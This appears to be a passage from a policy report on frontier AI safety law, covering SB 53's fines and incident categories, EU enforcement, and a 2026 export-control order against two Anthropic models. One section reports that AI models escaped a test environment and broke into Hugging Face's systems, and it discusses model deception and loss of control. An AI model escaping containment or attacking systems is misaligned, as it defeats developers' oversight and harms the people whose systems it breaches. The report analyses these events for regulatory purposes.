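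### What a fine changes

The earlier model of broken promises compared the cost of keeping a promise with the reputation a company could expect to lose by breaking it. A law adds an expected fine. If *q* is the chance that the company has to pay and *F* is the size of the fine, the company breaks its promise when

*C* > *p* × *L* + *q* × *F*

In the earlier example, keeping the promise cost $1.5 billion and the expected loss of reputation was $0.8 billion. The table adds the maximum fines for a company with $50 billion in annual turnover.

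| Law | Fine | Chance of paying it | Expected fine | Expected cost of breaking the promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | $0.8 billion | Breaks it |
| California | $1 million | 100% | $0.001 billion | $0.801 billion | Breaks it |
| European Union | $1.5 billion | 100% | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion | Keeps it |
| European Union, cautious enforcement | $1.5 billion | 40% | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion | Breaks it |

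California's fine is too small to affect the decision. The state would have to prove 700 violations, each fined at the $1 million maximum, to make up the missing $0.7 billion. Before the amendments listed in the California Legislature's analysis, the maximum was $10 million, and the state would still have needed 70 violations.

The European fine is large enough to deter a company that thinks it has at least a 47% chance of paying the full amount. Companies could easily put the chance lower if the regulator is slow, short of staff or afraid of a trade dispute. The Commission's power to restrict a model may deter companies more, because losing European customers could cost more than a fine.

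A small fine can still do some good. A court's finding that a company broke the law is harder to dismiss than a watchdog's accusation, so it could hurt the company's reputation more. Many executives also obey laws without calculating what a violation would cost. And some duties are so easy to meet that even a $1 million fine is enough to deter violations. For instance, a company gains little by withholding a finished safety report unless the report would embarrass it.

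### What law inherits from the frameworks

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules has the same faults as those rules, including vague promises to "consider" a pause. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must make as it implements its law.

Whether a company has complied with the law can depend on how its framework is worded. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The Midas Project argued that because OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the framework required protections against the model itself misbehaving. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those protections for models that could also act autonomously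 over long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule and was also the first to interpret it, though it may have been right about what it had meant. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not ask a court which reading was correct. An agency that approved frameworks in advance could have asked OpenAI to clarify the wording before the release.

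The law also lets companies change their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but no official has to accept the justification. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on this point because it allows no such delay. In the example above, openly revising the framework would cost the company $0.3 billion in reputational damage but no fine, so it remains the cheapest course under California's law.

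Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law did nothing to prevent it. Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and there is no sign that the law caused it. But a law that penalises companies only for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, or to put ambitious promises in a voluntary document and safer ones in the document they write for regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep separate voluntary and regulatory documents, though nobody has shown that they do it to avoid liability.

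The ban on misleading statements partly closes that loophole. It applies to anything a developer says, anywhere, about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A company that advertised a safeguard while knowing it was switched off could be fined even if its legal framework never mentioned the safeguard. The ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest mistake would probably not be penalized.

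Some of the law's duties, most clearly the deadline for safety reports, don't depend on a company's promises. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before it published a model card, and British parliamentarians could only complain. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The law exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but Google would struggle to claim that exemption for a release it called "experimental", because anyone could use the model for free.

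### The break-ins of 2026

The first serious test of these laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. These incidents were close to two routes to catastrophe named in SB 53, unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control.

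Yet the state concluded that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Theft of or tampering with model weights**, if it results in death or bodily injury.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.** The law defines such a risk by the figures of 50 people or $1 billion.
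- **Loss of control of a model**, if it causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls.** This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Nobody died or was injured in the break-in, which rules out the theft and loss-of-control categories, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Deception is the only category someone could plausibly argue for. A model that escapes from a test has got around its developer's controls but has not necessarily deceived anyone.

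Late amendments had limited some of these categories to incidents that cause harm. This spares companies from reporting every alarming test result, but officials may hear about a near miss only if the company volunteers it. Reports of near misses are the most useful kind for a danger that people may not get a second chance to correct. In this case the public found out because OpenAI chose to announce what had happened.

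States that copy a law to spare companies from conflicting rules also copy its mistakes. The engrossed Illinois bill defines critical safety incidents in the same words, so the break-in would not have triggered a report there either.

OpenAI's proposal to strengthen SB 53 after the break-in was the first from a major AI company. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill. Neither proposal would have guaranteed that the models stayed inside their test environment, but with a duty to report, disclosure would not have depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

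By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks, even if no one was hurt.

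The AI Act may not apply to these incidents. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue they fall under the Act's exemption for research. That exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that they never meant to test their models in the real world. If that argument succeeded, a developer would be exempt because it had lost control of a test.

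### A government order that stopped a model

The strongest action any government took in 2026 was based on export controls, not on safety frameworks. On June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

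Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A single letter had therefore suspended access to the models for 18 days, while no grade or open letter has ever taken a frontier model offline.

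It is hard to judge whether the order made anyone safer. The government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) appeared, so outsiders could not examine the government's reasons or tell what Anthropic would have to do to comply. Export controls are also an imprecise way to improve safety, because they distinguish between users by nationality, and an American can misuse a model as easily as a foreigner can.

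The order also complicates the choice between scrutiny and law, because an administration that had rejected licensing still stopped a model when it was worried enough, using powers that Congress had created for other purposes. Companies that oppose a safety statute may therefore face emergency orders instead of avoiding regulation. A statute could at least state the grounds for stopping a model, require officials to give reasons and let the company appeal.

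### What legislators may do next

Compulsory audits are the most likely addition to the state laws, although they were dropped from two earlier bills. CSIS records that California legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. The first version of New York's bill also required them, but the requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, by the consultancy MultiState, lists audits as something advocates had sought in both laws. Illinois has now adopted them and will provide the first evidence on whether they work. A pending bill in Michigan would also require audits, while one in Massachusetts would only make developers disclose whether they had used outside evaluators.

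Some officials want stronger powers. Governor Hochul said in September, when announcing a hire at New York's new AI oversight office, that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 1047 contained a similar duty, which was among its most controversial provisions. CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

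Congress could override state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override both existing and future ones. An executive order of December 2025 had already set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Several federal proposals are now circulating, including a plan from Senator Maria Cantwell and the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the act as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

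Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the state rules, because a patchwork of laws is costly and confusing. This argument is strong for AI laws in general, since states have introduced hundreds of bills, but weaker for frontier safety, where Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three similar state laws already amount to a national standard. OpenAI supports building a national standard from state laws, which it calls "reverse federalism".

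The effect of federal pre-emption would depend on what replaced the state laws. All three let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, and Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. Those conditions would have no effect if Congress overrode the state laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress replaced the state laws with one that made testing voluntary and did not require developers to follow a framework, Americans would have less binding regulation than they have now.

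Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reports an appetite for heavier regulation in the new Congress, but points out that any bill would have to survive a possible veto from a president who prefers a light touch. Londono hopes this will produce a modest compromise, but it could equally produce no law.

### The limits of law

Even existing laws will take years to produce much evidence. California's first public summary of incidents is due in January 2027, and officials must anonymize it. Illinois does not require companies to have a framework until 2028, and its first report on incidents is due in January 2029. By then, developers may have released several more generations of models.

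Officials also have to find people who understand those models. New York's oversight office announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, little more than three months before its law was due to take effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, and that the oversight office had opened registration for large developers. Illinois will at least have funding, because its engrossed bill charges large developers for the cost of administering the law. But the agencies will still have to compete for experts with the companies they oversee.

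Legislators also struggle to define which models to regulate. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that too broad a definition subjects harmless models to unnecessary rules. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply but can miss a dangerous model trained efficiently. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them.

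Borders also limit binding law. A state can fine a company that does business there, and the Commission can keep a model off the European market, but neither can stop a developer abroad from training a dangerous model. If that developer publishes the weights, people can download copies in places where no regulator will look for them. Confidentiality creates a smaller version of this problem inside the United States, because a report that a company files in New York doesn't automatically reach officials in California. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

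### What outsiders contribute where law exists

The state laws rely on outsiders to judge what companies publish. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose facts and lets investors decide whether to buy the shares. But investors have analysts to read the filings, and safety frameworks need similarly expert readers. No official in these states has to judge whether a framework that meets the legal requirements is any good, but graders can do this and tell the public what they find.

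Outsiders can also help with enforcement by comparing what a company did with what its framework required, as the Midas Project did, and reporting possible violations to the Attorney General. California must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents, although its Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review their reports. When a company revises its framework, outsiders can check whether its published justification makes sense. The Attorney General doesn't have to agree with their complaints, but a well-documented one could save a small office a lot of time.

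Law can in turn give graders better evidence. A large enough company will have to publish a framework and summaries of its risk assessments even if it ignores the Future of Life Institute's survey, and in Illinois it will also have to publish an audit report. Graders could then mark the company down for what these documents reveal, instead of having to guess what its failure to respond means.

The most useful evidence will mostly stay hidden from the public. California exempts incident reports, employees' reports and assessments of internal use from its public records law, and companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. Some of this secrecy is sensible, but it means only officials will see many of the warnings, and the public will depend on those officials to understand and act on them.
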